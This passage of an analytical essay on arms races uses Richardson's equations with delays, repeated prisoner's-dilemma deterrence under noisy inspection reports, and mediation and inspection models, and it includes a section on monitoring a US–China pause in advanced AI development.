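If the swings kept growing, a country would eventually have fewer than zero weapons, so the simple equations cannot describe the long run. Faria and Martynyuk also study a version in which hostility changes with the size of the arsenals. Near the threshold, the countries may settle into a regular cycle of buildup and détente if hostility levels off as arsenals grow, but even a small disturbance may push them into escalation if hostility accelerates.

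### When only the reply to the rival is late

A government usually knows what its own forces cost well before it knows what its rival is building. Suppose, then, that it replies to its rival *τ* years late but responds to its own burden at once:

*dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g*

If B is late in the same way and *ab* exceeds *kl*, the balance survives a delay of any length. The proof is short. Any departure from the balance is made up of parts that grow or shrink as *e*^(*λt*), where *λ* is a solution of:

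*(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl·e^(−2λτ)*

If a part does not die away, the real part of its *λ* is zero or positive. Then *λ* + *a* is at least *a* in size and *λ* + *b* is at least *b*, so the left side is at least *ab* in size. The exponential on the right is at most 1 in size, so the right side is at most *kl*. But *ab* is larger than *kl*, so the two sides cannot be equal. Every solution therefore has a negative real part, and every departure dies away.

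The example in which A permanently adds one unit shows the same result without the algebra. A slower reply delays each round but does not change its size. If each round is 0.36 times the size of the previous one, the rounds shrink whether they are two years apart or ten.

Mathematicians have known this result for some time, mostly from work on general equations and on animal populations. Hofbauer and So (2000), in *Diagonal dominance and harmless off-diagonal delays*, proved a version for any number of linear equations. For two equations, Hara gives an exact condition for the balance to stay stable under any pair of delays, so A and B need not be equally late. Gopalsamy (1984), in *Delayed responses and stability in two-species systems*, had shown something similar for competing species and for predators and prey. If each species limits its own numbers strongly and without delay, delays in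 its effect on the other species cannot make their balance unstable.

Gopalsamy adds that a delay can still slow the return to balance, as it does here. If both countries start above 50 by the same amount, the excess halves in about 3.5 years without a delay and in about 5.8 years with a two-year delay. But the seesaw is much weaker. When A starts at 60 and B at 40, they are nearly level after two years. A then dips to about 48 and B reaches about 52 before the gap closes.

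Real governments may also be slow to respond to their own costs. *Stability in a linear delay system without instantaneous negative feedback* (Tang and Zou, 2002) gives a condition that covers this case. Applied to the same constants, it guarantees that the balance will remain stable under any delay in replying to the rival, as long as each government responds to its own costs within about 1.1 years, or roughly one annual budget cycle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the balance might remain stable even if governments took longer to respond to their own costs.

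### When the race is already running away

If *kl* exceeds *ab*, delay can't stop the race. At *λ* = 0, the left side of the last equation is *ab*, which is smaller than the right side, *kl*. As *λ* increases, the left side grows without limit and the right side shrinks towards zero, so the two sides are equal at some positive *λ*. The solution therefore always has a part that grows at rate *λ*. A longer delay lowers this rate but never brings it to zero.

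With *a* = *b* = 0.2 and *k* = *l* = 0.5, arms double about every 2.3 years if the countries reply at once. A two-year delay in replying to the rival lengthens the doubling time to about 4.3 years, and a ten-year delay to about 11 years. Over a decade of steady growth with the two-year delay, arms would grow about fivefold instead of twentyfold. This much slower growth leaves more time for a settlement, but arms are still growing when the decade ends.

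The table compares the effect of a two-year delay on both sets of constants.

| What is two years late | *a* = *b* = 0.5, *k* = *l* = 0.3 | *a* = *b* = 0.2, *k* = *l* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A shared excess halves every 3.5 years | Arms double every 2.3 years |
| Reply to the rival | A shared excess halves every 5.8 years | Arms double every 4.3 years |
| Reply to the rival and response to own burden | The gap swings back and forth, growing very slowly | Arms double every 3.5 years |

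Delaying everything is worse in both columns than delaying only the reply to the rival. In the right-hand column it still slows the race, but less than delaying only the reply does, because each government is also late to notice that it is spending too much.

To stop the race, the countries would have to change the constants by becoming less fearful of each other's arms or more sensitive to the cost of their own. Once they were past the tipping point, reducing grievance would be enough only if it raised the tipping point above their current level of arms.

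### Which decisions to slow

Delaying a government's reply to a rival is different from slowing all its military decisions. A rule that a government must give notice before ordering new weapons, or check a report before acting on it, mostly delays the reply. A procurement system that takes years to cancel a programme also delays the government's response to the burden of military spending. An outsider that wants to slow a race should try to hold up new orders while leaving each government free to cut its spending quickly.

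It is sometimes unclear which of these a particular delay affects, partly because Richardson's constants can be interpreted in several ways. Smith points out that *a* and *b* could stand for fatigue, as Richardson intended, for the speed at which a country adjusts its forces to a target, or for bureaucratic inertia. A defence ministry can compare its forces with a target almost immediately. Fatigue may take years to affect policy if it has to work through taxes and elections, in which case Faria and Martynyuk's threshold is a more serious concern.

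The model also leaves out the main reason for wanting a slower reply, which is to give governments time to think. In the model, a government that waits two years still replies to its rival's earlier arms as strongly as it would have at the time. It cannot use the two years to discover that a suspected missile defence is really an anti-aircraft system and then decide not to reply. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they model reflexive buildups. If governments do use the time to think, a delay could calm a race more than the equations suggest.

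Other omissions point the opposite way. In the model, neither country plans ahead, so neither can exploit the other's slowness by cheating, and neither forecasts. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) reports that in a related model the balance is stable if both countries react only to present arms, but may not be if they also use the rate of change to predict future arms and invest accordingly. A government that has agreed to wait two years might therefore base its reply on the arms it expects its rival to have by then, and lose much of the benefit of waiting.

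A third country can also upset a balance between two. With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3, any two countries settle. If three such countries all fear one another, each adds 0.6 units of arms for every unit that each of the other two holds, but the burden of its own arms removes only 0.5 for every unit it holds, so all three race. Delaying their replies would slow that race but not end it.

The evidence for the equations is thin. Richardson called his treatment "a caricature", and his fuller 1939 version allowed for submission, since arms can intimidate a rival as well as provoke it. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) loosened the limits on the constants to allow for alliances and peacekeeping, which produced new patterns of conflict. They also examined how random shocks affect stability. India and Pakistan provide some of the clearer statistical support,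 but Smith reports that the relationship between their military budgets apparently broke down after 1997, around when both countries tested nuclear weapons.

Even Richardson's close fit for the years before 1914 has other possible explanations. Smith notes that military spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Even if the alliances were reacting to each other, the slope of 0.73 gives only the difference between *k* and *a*. If they were replying at once, spending above the tipping point doubled in just under a year. A one-year delay in replying to the rival would have lengthened that to about 1.6 years if *a* was 0.1, and to about 1.9 years if it was 0.5.

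## When does waiting to reply invite cheating?

Real governments, unlike the countries in Richardson's model, may notice that a rival is slow to reply and exploit the delay by cheating. Game theorists usually study this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon. Each year, each state gets a benefit of 3 if neither builds it and 1 if both do. If only one builds it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Within a single year, each state gets more by building, whether or not the other builds, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore build, and each gets 1.

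### Quick replies and perfect information

Two states that expect to face each other for many years can escape this result, because each can answer the other's cheating later. Suppose each sees everything the other does, and plans to keep the agreement until the other builds and then to build for good. A cheater gains 2 a year until its rival replies and loses 2 a year from then on. If its government gives each year 10 per cent less weight than the year before, cheating leaves the state worse off overall if the reply takes six years, but better off if it takes seven. With 20 per cent less weight each year, cheating leaves it worse off only if the reply comes within three years.

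In symbols, let the reaction time be *D* years and let each year count *δ* times as much as the year before. The threat of a reply deters cheating only if:

*δ^D ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2*

A longer reaction time therefore weakens deterrence even when the reply is certain. Laboratory evidence points the same way. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) lists a 2012 finding by Friedman and Oprea that people cooperate more in a one-minute prisoner's dilemma when they can change their move at any time than when the minute is divided into eight fixed periods.

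A quick reply makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to build, each does best by building too, however fast they can react.

### Unreliable reports

Governments rarely see everything a rival does. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies players who have imperfect information about each other's actions. It compares the effects of making the players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information sooner. With perfect information these changes are equivalent, because each leads a player who is thinking of cheating to give more weight to the eventual reply. With imperfect information, greater patience still helps players cooperate. But if the players are already patient, quicker reports and more frequent changes of action reduce the possibilities for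 cooperation.

Because some alarms are false, a state that replies to every one will sometimes punish a rival that has kept the agreement, which harms both states. If it waits for several reports and considers them together, it can tell cheating from error more reliably.

Suppose an inspector issues three reports on a rival, and each has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm if the rival is honest and a 70 per cent chance if it is cheating. If the errors are independent, a state that replies to any single alarm will reply to an honest rival 27.1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³) and to a cheat 97.3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). If it waits until at least two of the three reports raise an alarm, those chances fall to 2.8 and 78.4 per cent. Waiting for the second alarm prevents about nine-tenths of the false replies but reduces the chance of replying to a cheat by about a fifth.

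A reply deters cheating only if the extra loss a state expects from cheating exceeds its gain. Under the single-alarm rule, cheating raises the chance of a reply by 70.2 percentage points, so the reply must inflict a loss of more than 1/0.702, or about 1.42, times the gain. An honest state still suffers that reply 27.1 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.39 times that gain. The table gives the same calculation for each rule, ignoring discounting and counting the gain from cheating throughout the three reports as 1.

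| Alarms needed for a reply | False replies | Real cheating detected | Cost of reply needed to deter | Average loss to an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 97.3% | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 78.4% | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 34.3% | 2.92 | 0.003 |

The table assumes that a state either cheats during all three reporting intervals or not at all. If it can change course between reports, it might cheat during only one interval and gain a third as much. Under the two-of-three rule, this would raise the chance of a reply only from 2.8 to 13.6 per cent. To deter such cheating, the reply would have to inflict a loss of 3.09, and an honest state would lose 0.09 on average. That is less than the 0.17 it would lose if its rival answered each alarm separately with a smaller reply. In this example, considering the reports together roughly halves an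 honest state's average loss, and making states keep to one course for longer roughly halves it again.

The reports also have to arrive together. If they came one at a time, a state that knew the first two were clean could cheat during the third interval without risk, since a single alarm would not trigger a reply.

Patience matters because the replies in the example can be large and come late. In a repeated game, a large reply usually means a long period of mutual arming. That prospect will not deter a government that cares little about the future, and delaying the reply weakens the deterrent further.

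Waiting does less harm when a government has more time to spare. In the example in the opening section, a government had six months to spare after it learned of a rival's programme. If reports come every two months and the government learned of the programme from the first, it could wait four months for two more and still commit in time. With three months to spare, it could wait for one more.

An alarm is also more likely to be false when cheating is rare. If the rival cheats one time in ten, a state that replies to any single alarm will be right only about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent if it waits for two out of three.

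These gains depend on the errors being independent. A shadow in a photograph misled analysts about the Tallinn missile, and three reports based on that photograph would have been worth little more than one. A government that waits for more evidence should therefore look for a different kind, such as from a visit to the site or a check for nuclear warhead storage there.

### Leniency in the laboratory

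Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond when they can't tell cheating from accident. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play the prisoner's dilemma over computers with anonymous partners. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so a pairing lasted about eight rounds on average. In each round, a player could cooperate by paying 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session, or defect by paying nothing. In the main sessions the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

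When the benefit was 3 units, a player who cared only about winnings had no good reason to cooperate, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. At 4, 5 and 8 units, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent. At these higher benefits, players whose partner defected for the first time cooperated again in the next round about two-thirds of the time. When the benefit was 8 units and the computer made no errors, they did so only 42 per cent of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

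Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber used the players' choices to estimate how many were using each of 20 strategies. They then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix. The table gives average winnings per pairing, in units, for some of the strategies.

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect for good after any defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
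| Defect for good after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat: defect once after each defection | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect in the first round, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

In the sessions with larger benefits, the most successful strategies people used did not retaliate for a first defection. But when the benefit was 8 units, tit-for-two-tats earned only 2 per cent more than tit-for-tat, which retaliates at once and then forgives. The players who lost heavily to accidents were those who retaliated at once and never stopped. Either waiting for three bad rounds before retaliating or forgiving afterwards avoided most of that loss.

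This matters for arms races because governments find it hard to undo a reply. The American MIRV programme continued after the CIA changed its mind about Tallinn. A state that can't easily cancel a weapon is closer to the unforgiving player than to tit-for-tat, and has more to gain from waiting before it commits.

The last row of the table shows that lenient players could be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and then behaved well would have earned slightly more than a lenient player in every session. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player could defect every other round and, barring errors, never be punished. Hardly anyone tried these strategies. The best of them would have earned only slightly more than the best cooperative strategy when the benefit was 8 units, but over 5 per cent more when it was 4. Leniency was therefore safest where both players had most to gain from cooperating.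 Where the benefit was 3 units, always defecting earned the most.

Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments, including this one, with new participants. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11, and the average effect was about two-thirds of the original size. According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, this experiment replicated successfully. The replication tested whether people cooperate more when the benefit is 4 units than when it is 3, but not whether lenient players do better.

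The players also decided in little more than a second, for a few cents a round, and no single defection could put a partner permanently ahead. A single violation of an arms agreement might, so a state that forgives the first one may not get a second chance to reply.

### When the two sides see the evidence at different times

If one government learns of a violation in March and replies in April, but its rival's leaders don't learn of the violation until June, they may mistake the reply for an unprovoked buildup and respond to it. More accurate reports would not prevent this, because the problem is that one side sees the evidence before the other.

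Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, studied players who receive information late, at different times, and without knowing what the others have received. In their solution, the players wait to respond until all the evidence about a period has probably arrived. If every report arrives within three months, for example, the states answer January's conduct in May, February's in June and so on. This divides the months into four separate "threads". January, May and September belong to one thread, and what happens in it has no effect on the other three.

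Within a thread, each state has all the relevant reports before it acts, so the game works as if there were no lag. But each reply comes four months after the conduct it answers, so states give it less weight. With the earlier benefits of 5, 3 and 1 now counted by the month, if states could reply the next month, each would need to give that month at least half the weight of the present one for cooperation to hold. With four threads, each must give the next month at least 0.84 of the present month's weight, which is the fourth root of a half. If the states are patient enough, they can still achieve anything they could have achieved without the lag.

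This argument works only if every report includes the date of the conduct it describes. If a government learned only that a rival had built missiles at some point, it would not know which thread the report belonged to.

If reports can be arbitrarily late, waiting makes it less likely that the two sides have seen different evidence, but can't rule it out. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers show that two players can still cooperate if their reports are almost perfect once they arrive. For less accurate reports, their proof assumes the players can exchange messages in every period about what they have seen. Rivals may not trust each other's messages, which is one reason to involve a mediator.

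### When a cheat can get decisively ahead

In a repeated game, the victim of cheating can always reply later, but with some weapons that might not be possible. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this danger for an agreement to pause the development of the most advanced AI. The test case is a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

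In the model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas spread as the gap closes. During the pause, neither country improves its AI, but both keep installing computer chips. A secret programme that starts later in the pause can therefore use more computing power and catch up sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

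The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The leader can reply in time only if inspectors find a secret programme within that window. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance that none arrives within a window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*).

Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts its programme and both get the 1.0 of a race. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*), and complying is at least as good if *e*^(−*mw*) is no more than 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. Taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

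*m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383*

The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. Monitoring costs each country 27 units for every finding a month, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 units more to each than a race, so they will pay for at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, the critical window.

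| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. These figures assume that the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting takes one month, the agreement can hold only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because the catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause.

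The falling catch-up time also makes a fixed deadline for detecting violations unsafe as the pause goes on. If the follower starts a secret programme at month 12, it catches up 8.61 months later. A one-year deadline was adequate at the start of the pause, but inspectors could now meet it by finding the programme after ten months, when the leader would already have lost its lead.

In this model, a country can be deterred even when a breakout (a secret attempt to get ahead) would probably succeed. At the threshold, a breakout succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and the country complies only because the 32 per cent chance of failure makes the gamble no better than complying. To hold the chance of success to 10 per cent, a government would need 0.192 findings a month at the start of the pause, six times as many as at the threshold. That would cost 5.2 units, about twice the entire value of the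 agreement.

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any particular date, because the dates depend on inputs that are mostly assumptions. Gan chose the value of AI leadership, the risks of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9, even with an immediate restart. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement hold until month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule out the agreement from the start.

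An even larger assumption is that the leader loses something decisive as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the leader could safely reply slowly.

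The critical window depends heavily on the value of a temporary lead. If an undetected breakout were worth 2.6 instead of 3.2, the window would fall from 6.89 months to just over one month. States whose nuclear forces can survive an attack have more time to reply for much the same reason.

Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

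The threat to restart the race must also be credible. It is credible in the main example, because a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets only 0.6, less than it would get from a race. But in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race carries a much higher risk of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

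### How long to spend checking an alarm

In Gan's model, every finding of cheating is true, so checking one has no benefit. A month spent checking would do the same damage as a month's delay in restarting.

A rough extension of the model adds some chance that a false alarm restarts the race, whether or not anyone is cheating. This leaves the condition for deterrence unchanged, because it reduces the advantages of complying and of cheating in the same proportion. But it makes the agreement worth less, so the countries will fund less monitoring and need a longer window.

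The single-alarm rule carries a 27.1 per cent chance of a false reply, which raises the critical window to 9.46 months, so the agreement can hold only until about month 9. The two-of-three rule cuts that chance to 2.8 per cent and the window to 7.09 months, so the agreement can hold until about month 18 if checking takes no time. A check is worth making only if it takes no longer than the difference between the two windows, about 2.4 months. A one-month check would let the agreement last until about month 14, but a three-month check would end it before month 7, sooner than replying to every alarm would.

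A check that also dismissed some true findings would be less useful. If it dismissed a fifth of them, the countries could justify spending only about two and a half weeks on it.

Waiting therefore makes sense when alarms are often false and there is plenty of time to spare. The Tallinn alarm, for example, was false, and the United States could have tolerated a late reply. In Gan's pause, a government might have a couple of months to check an alarm during the first half-year but almost no time by month 18. A waiting period in such an agreement would have to shorten as the pause went on.

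## What can a third party do that the rivals cannot?

A government with only a couple of months to check an alarm may need outside help. Its rival has a reason to lie, and its own intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside the suspected factory. An outsider may be able to get in, or may have some other way to make waiting safer. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner, 2022) surveys the tools that outsiders use to end wars, from mediation to military and economic measures. Similar tools can slow an arms race, but they affect different parts of the timing.

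In the opening section's example, the rival's weapon took 36 months. The government detected it after 12 months and needed 18 more to field a reply, which left 6 months to spare. The table shows the effect of six things a third party might do.

| What the outsider does | What changes | Time to spare (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the rival and finds the programme at month 3 | Detection lag is shorter | 15 |
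| Receives a notification on the day the programme starts and passes it on | Detection lag disappears | 18 |
| Brokers a notice period of six months before any start | Warning begins before the programme does | 24 |
| Withholds credit or parts, so that the rival needs another 12 months | The rival's fielding time is longer | 18 |
| Guarantees forces that can arrive within three months | The guarantor's forces stand in for the slow reply | 21 |
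| Holds and pools information from both sides | The government can use its decision lag better | 6 |

An inspection that begins only after the alarm uses up some of the six months instead of adding to them. Lenders have leverage only over a state that has to borrow, as British bankers had over Argentina and Chile in 1902.

Rivals can do some of these things without help, such as notifying each other, agreeing on a notice period or admitting each other's inspectors. But only an outsider can hear a secret from each side and act on both without revealing either to the other side, and this affects how much the two sides arm.

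### How talks can encourage arming

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that want the same thing, such as a piece of territory. Suppose it is worth 100. Each state first decides in secret whether to arm, at a cost of 6. They then make demands, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 100. War destroys 20 of the 100. Two equally strong states each expect 40 from a war, while a strong state fighting a weak one expects 60 and the weak one expects 20.

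In the best outcome available without talks, strong states demand 60 and weak states demand 40. Two strong states therefore fight. Two weak states demand only 80 in total and share what is left, so each gets 50. Arming gains a state 10 if its rival is weak (60 instead of 50) and nothing if its rival is strong (40 either way). If each state arms with probability *q*, the expected gain from arming is 10(1 − *q*), which equals the cost of 6 when *q* is 40 per cent. At that rate, neither state has a reason to arm more or less often, and both are strong, and fight, 16 per cent of the time.

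Suppose the two governments first meet and tell each other how strong they are, and in one case out of ten these talks let two strong states settle for 50 each. If they still armed 40 per cent of the time, the chance of war would fall to 14.4 per cent. But a strong state now sometimes gets 50 where it used to get 40, so arming is worth more. The expected gain from arming becomes 10(1 − 0.9*q*), which equals 6 only when *q* reaches 44.4 per cent. The chance of war is then 17.8 per cent, higher than without talks.

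War becomes more common because it is the only penalty for arming in secret. A strong state's risk of war must stay at 40 per cent to discourage further arming, and more strong states now face that risk.

### Why a mediator should keep some things back

In direct talks, a weak state that admits its weakness to a strong one has to settle for 40. It might do better by confiding in a mediator. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who meets each government privately and then proposes a settlement. The mediator has no information of their own, no money to offer and no power to enforce anything. The paper compares this mediator with an arbitrator, whose decisions are binding.

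Suppose each state has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. The best arbitrator would award a strong state 57.5 out of 100 against a weak one. A mediator can't propose that, because the offer would reveal that the rival is weak, and the strong state would then fight, expecting to get 60. So the mediator proposes a 60–40 split in three-quarters of these cases and an equal split in the rest, which gives the strong state the same 57.5 on average.

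A strong state accepts the equal split because it can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The mediator also proposes an equal split in 37.5 per cent of cases where both states are strong. For a strong state, the chance of meeting a weak rival and being offered 50 is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the chance of meeting a strong rival and being offered 50 is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. A strong state that is offered 50 is therefore equally likely to face either kind of rival. War would bring it 60 against a weak rival and 40 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it gains nothing by refusing.

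When both states report that they are strong, the mediator quits in the other 62.5 per cent of cases, and they fight. This gives weak states a reason to report honestly, because one that claimed to be strong might end up at war with a strong rival. The overall chance of war is 10 per cent, the same as an arbitrator with full powers would achieve.

Hörner and colleagues take each state's strength as given. Meirowitz and colleagues add the earlier decision to arm, and find that this kind of mediator also discourages arming, because the vague proposals raise a weak state's average share but give a strong state no more than it could have got by fighting.

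| | Chance of war if each state armed 40% of the time | Chance that each state arms once both adjust | Chance of war once both adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks | 14.4% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Mediator | 10% | 36.4% | 10.9% |

The last figure is slightly above 10 per cent because bluffing is safer when fewer states are strong, so the mediator has to quit more often to deter it. Meirowitz and colleagues also prove that widening the mediator's mandate from settling the dispute to also discouraging arming would not improve the result.

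This mediator reduces what a government can gain by arming before it knows what its rival has done, but it doesn't lengthen anyone's reaction time. The results apply when the cost of arming is moderate, which in this example means a narrow range between 5 and about 6.7.

These mediation results also depend on the mediator's threat to quit. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objects that a mediator who wants peace would not deliberately let a war happen after learning enough to prevent it. Meirowitz and colleagues reply that experienced mediators do set rules for when they will quit, and cite an interview with Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who took part in mediation connected with the Bosnian war. They add that their results still hold if there is a small chance that the mediator cannot quit. Hörner and colleagues concede that if mediators can't commit to quitting,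 mediation may work no better than direct talks. A permanent body that handles many disputes probably has more reason to keep to its rules than an envoy sent to settle one.

### Why states refuse inspection

Unlike a mediator, who depends on what governments choose to reveal, inspectors can look for themselves, but what they see may be useful to an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this "transparency–security trade-off" is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would abandon the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively.

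The first requirement has a simple form if the future counts as much as the present. A state will keep an agreement not to arm if:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses once its arming comes to light. *G* is the gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the chance of detection must be at least one in three.

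Suppose satellites alone give a one in five chance of detecting a violation, and the states need a chance above 30 per cent to accept an agreement, so they also need inspectors. If any inspection that raises the chance above 30 per cent also reveals how to destroy the inspected state's air defences, the states cannot agree, because no inspection is both informative enough and safe enough.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, an agreement would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never agreed. This result would not hold for Gan's AI pause, where monitoring is expensive and the leader gives up some of its advantage by stopping.

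Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to check that Germany remained weaker. Britain refused to accept them for its own forces, partly because they would have exposed the Admiralty's dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards and so could be monitored without inspectors.

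Iraq suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq had not had to choose between proving it had disarmed and protecting Saddam, it would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is easier to believe than the second, because the United States was already backing coups and may have wanted more than disarmament.

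They point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how large those races were, not how much arming the trade-off caused.

### An inspector who reports only "compliant" or "not compliant"

The trade-off might disappear if an outsider saw everything and told the other side only whether the state was complying. In the model, this would raise the chance of detection without giving the other side any military advantage. Coe and Vaynman suggest such a monitor, and they describe a device that worked similarly in their account of the 1987 treaty that eliminated the SS-20 and the Pershing II.

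In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to a single missile factory and designed a sensor for its exit that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments came to see little risk in this arrangement.

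Politics also helped, because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that domestic change, such as a new leader, can persuade states to risk an agreement with intensive verification even if they had expected deception.

The safest instrument never collects the sensitive information. Human inspectors who promise to say only "compliant" are less secure than the sensor, because they still know everything else they saw. A spy on the team can pass it on, as reportedly happened when the CIA penetrated the UN commission inspecting Iraq. A promise to write a short report would have given Saddam little reason to admit inspectors to his private quarters. A one-word verdict would have suited interwar Britain better, since its secret was how far its stocks had fallen, and "compliant"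 would not have revealed that. But Britain would still have had to trust the people who counted the stocks.

A one-word verdict also makes it harder to judge an alarm. The inspector in the previous section raises an alarm 70 per cent of the time if a state is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it is honest. If one state in ten cheats, a single finding of "not compliant" will be right about 44 per cent of the time. A government that knows the finding rests on one photograph can ask for another kind of evidence, but if it hears only the verdict, it has to trust it or ignore it, and may arm reflexively if it assumes the worst. The accused state also can't easily clear its name without revealing what the short report was supposed to protect. The inspector would therefore need to gather several kinds of evidence before announcing anything, and to publish its error rates in advance.

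Even certifying that a state is compliant can reveal too much. If an agreement bans a weapon altogether, a rival learns from the certification that the state doesn't have one. In the bargaining model, a strong state that learns this will demand 60, and the mediator prevents wars partly by hiding it. So a body that both certifies disarmament and mediates disputes would have to publish information as an inspector that it should conceal as a mediator. This conflict between roles is mildest when the inspector can certify both sides at once, because then neither has a secret advantage to exploit.

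### Whose word will a government take?

Kydd argues that a neutral mediator may be hard to believe. A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession, whether or not this is true. A government is more likely to believe such a warning from a friend, who would have told it to stand firm if the other side were weak.

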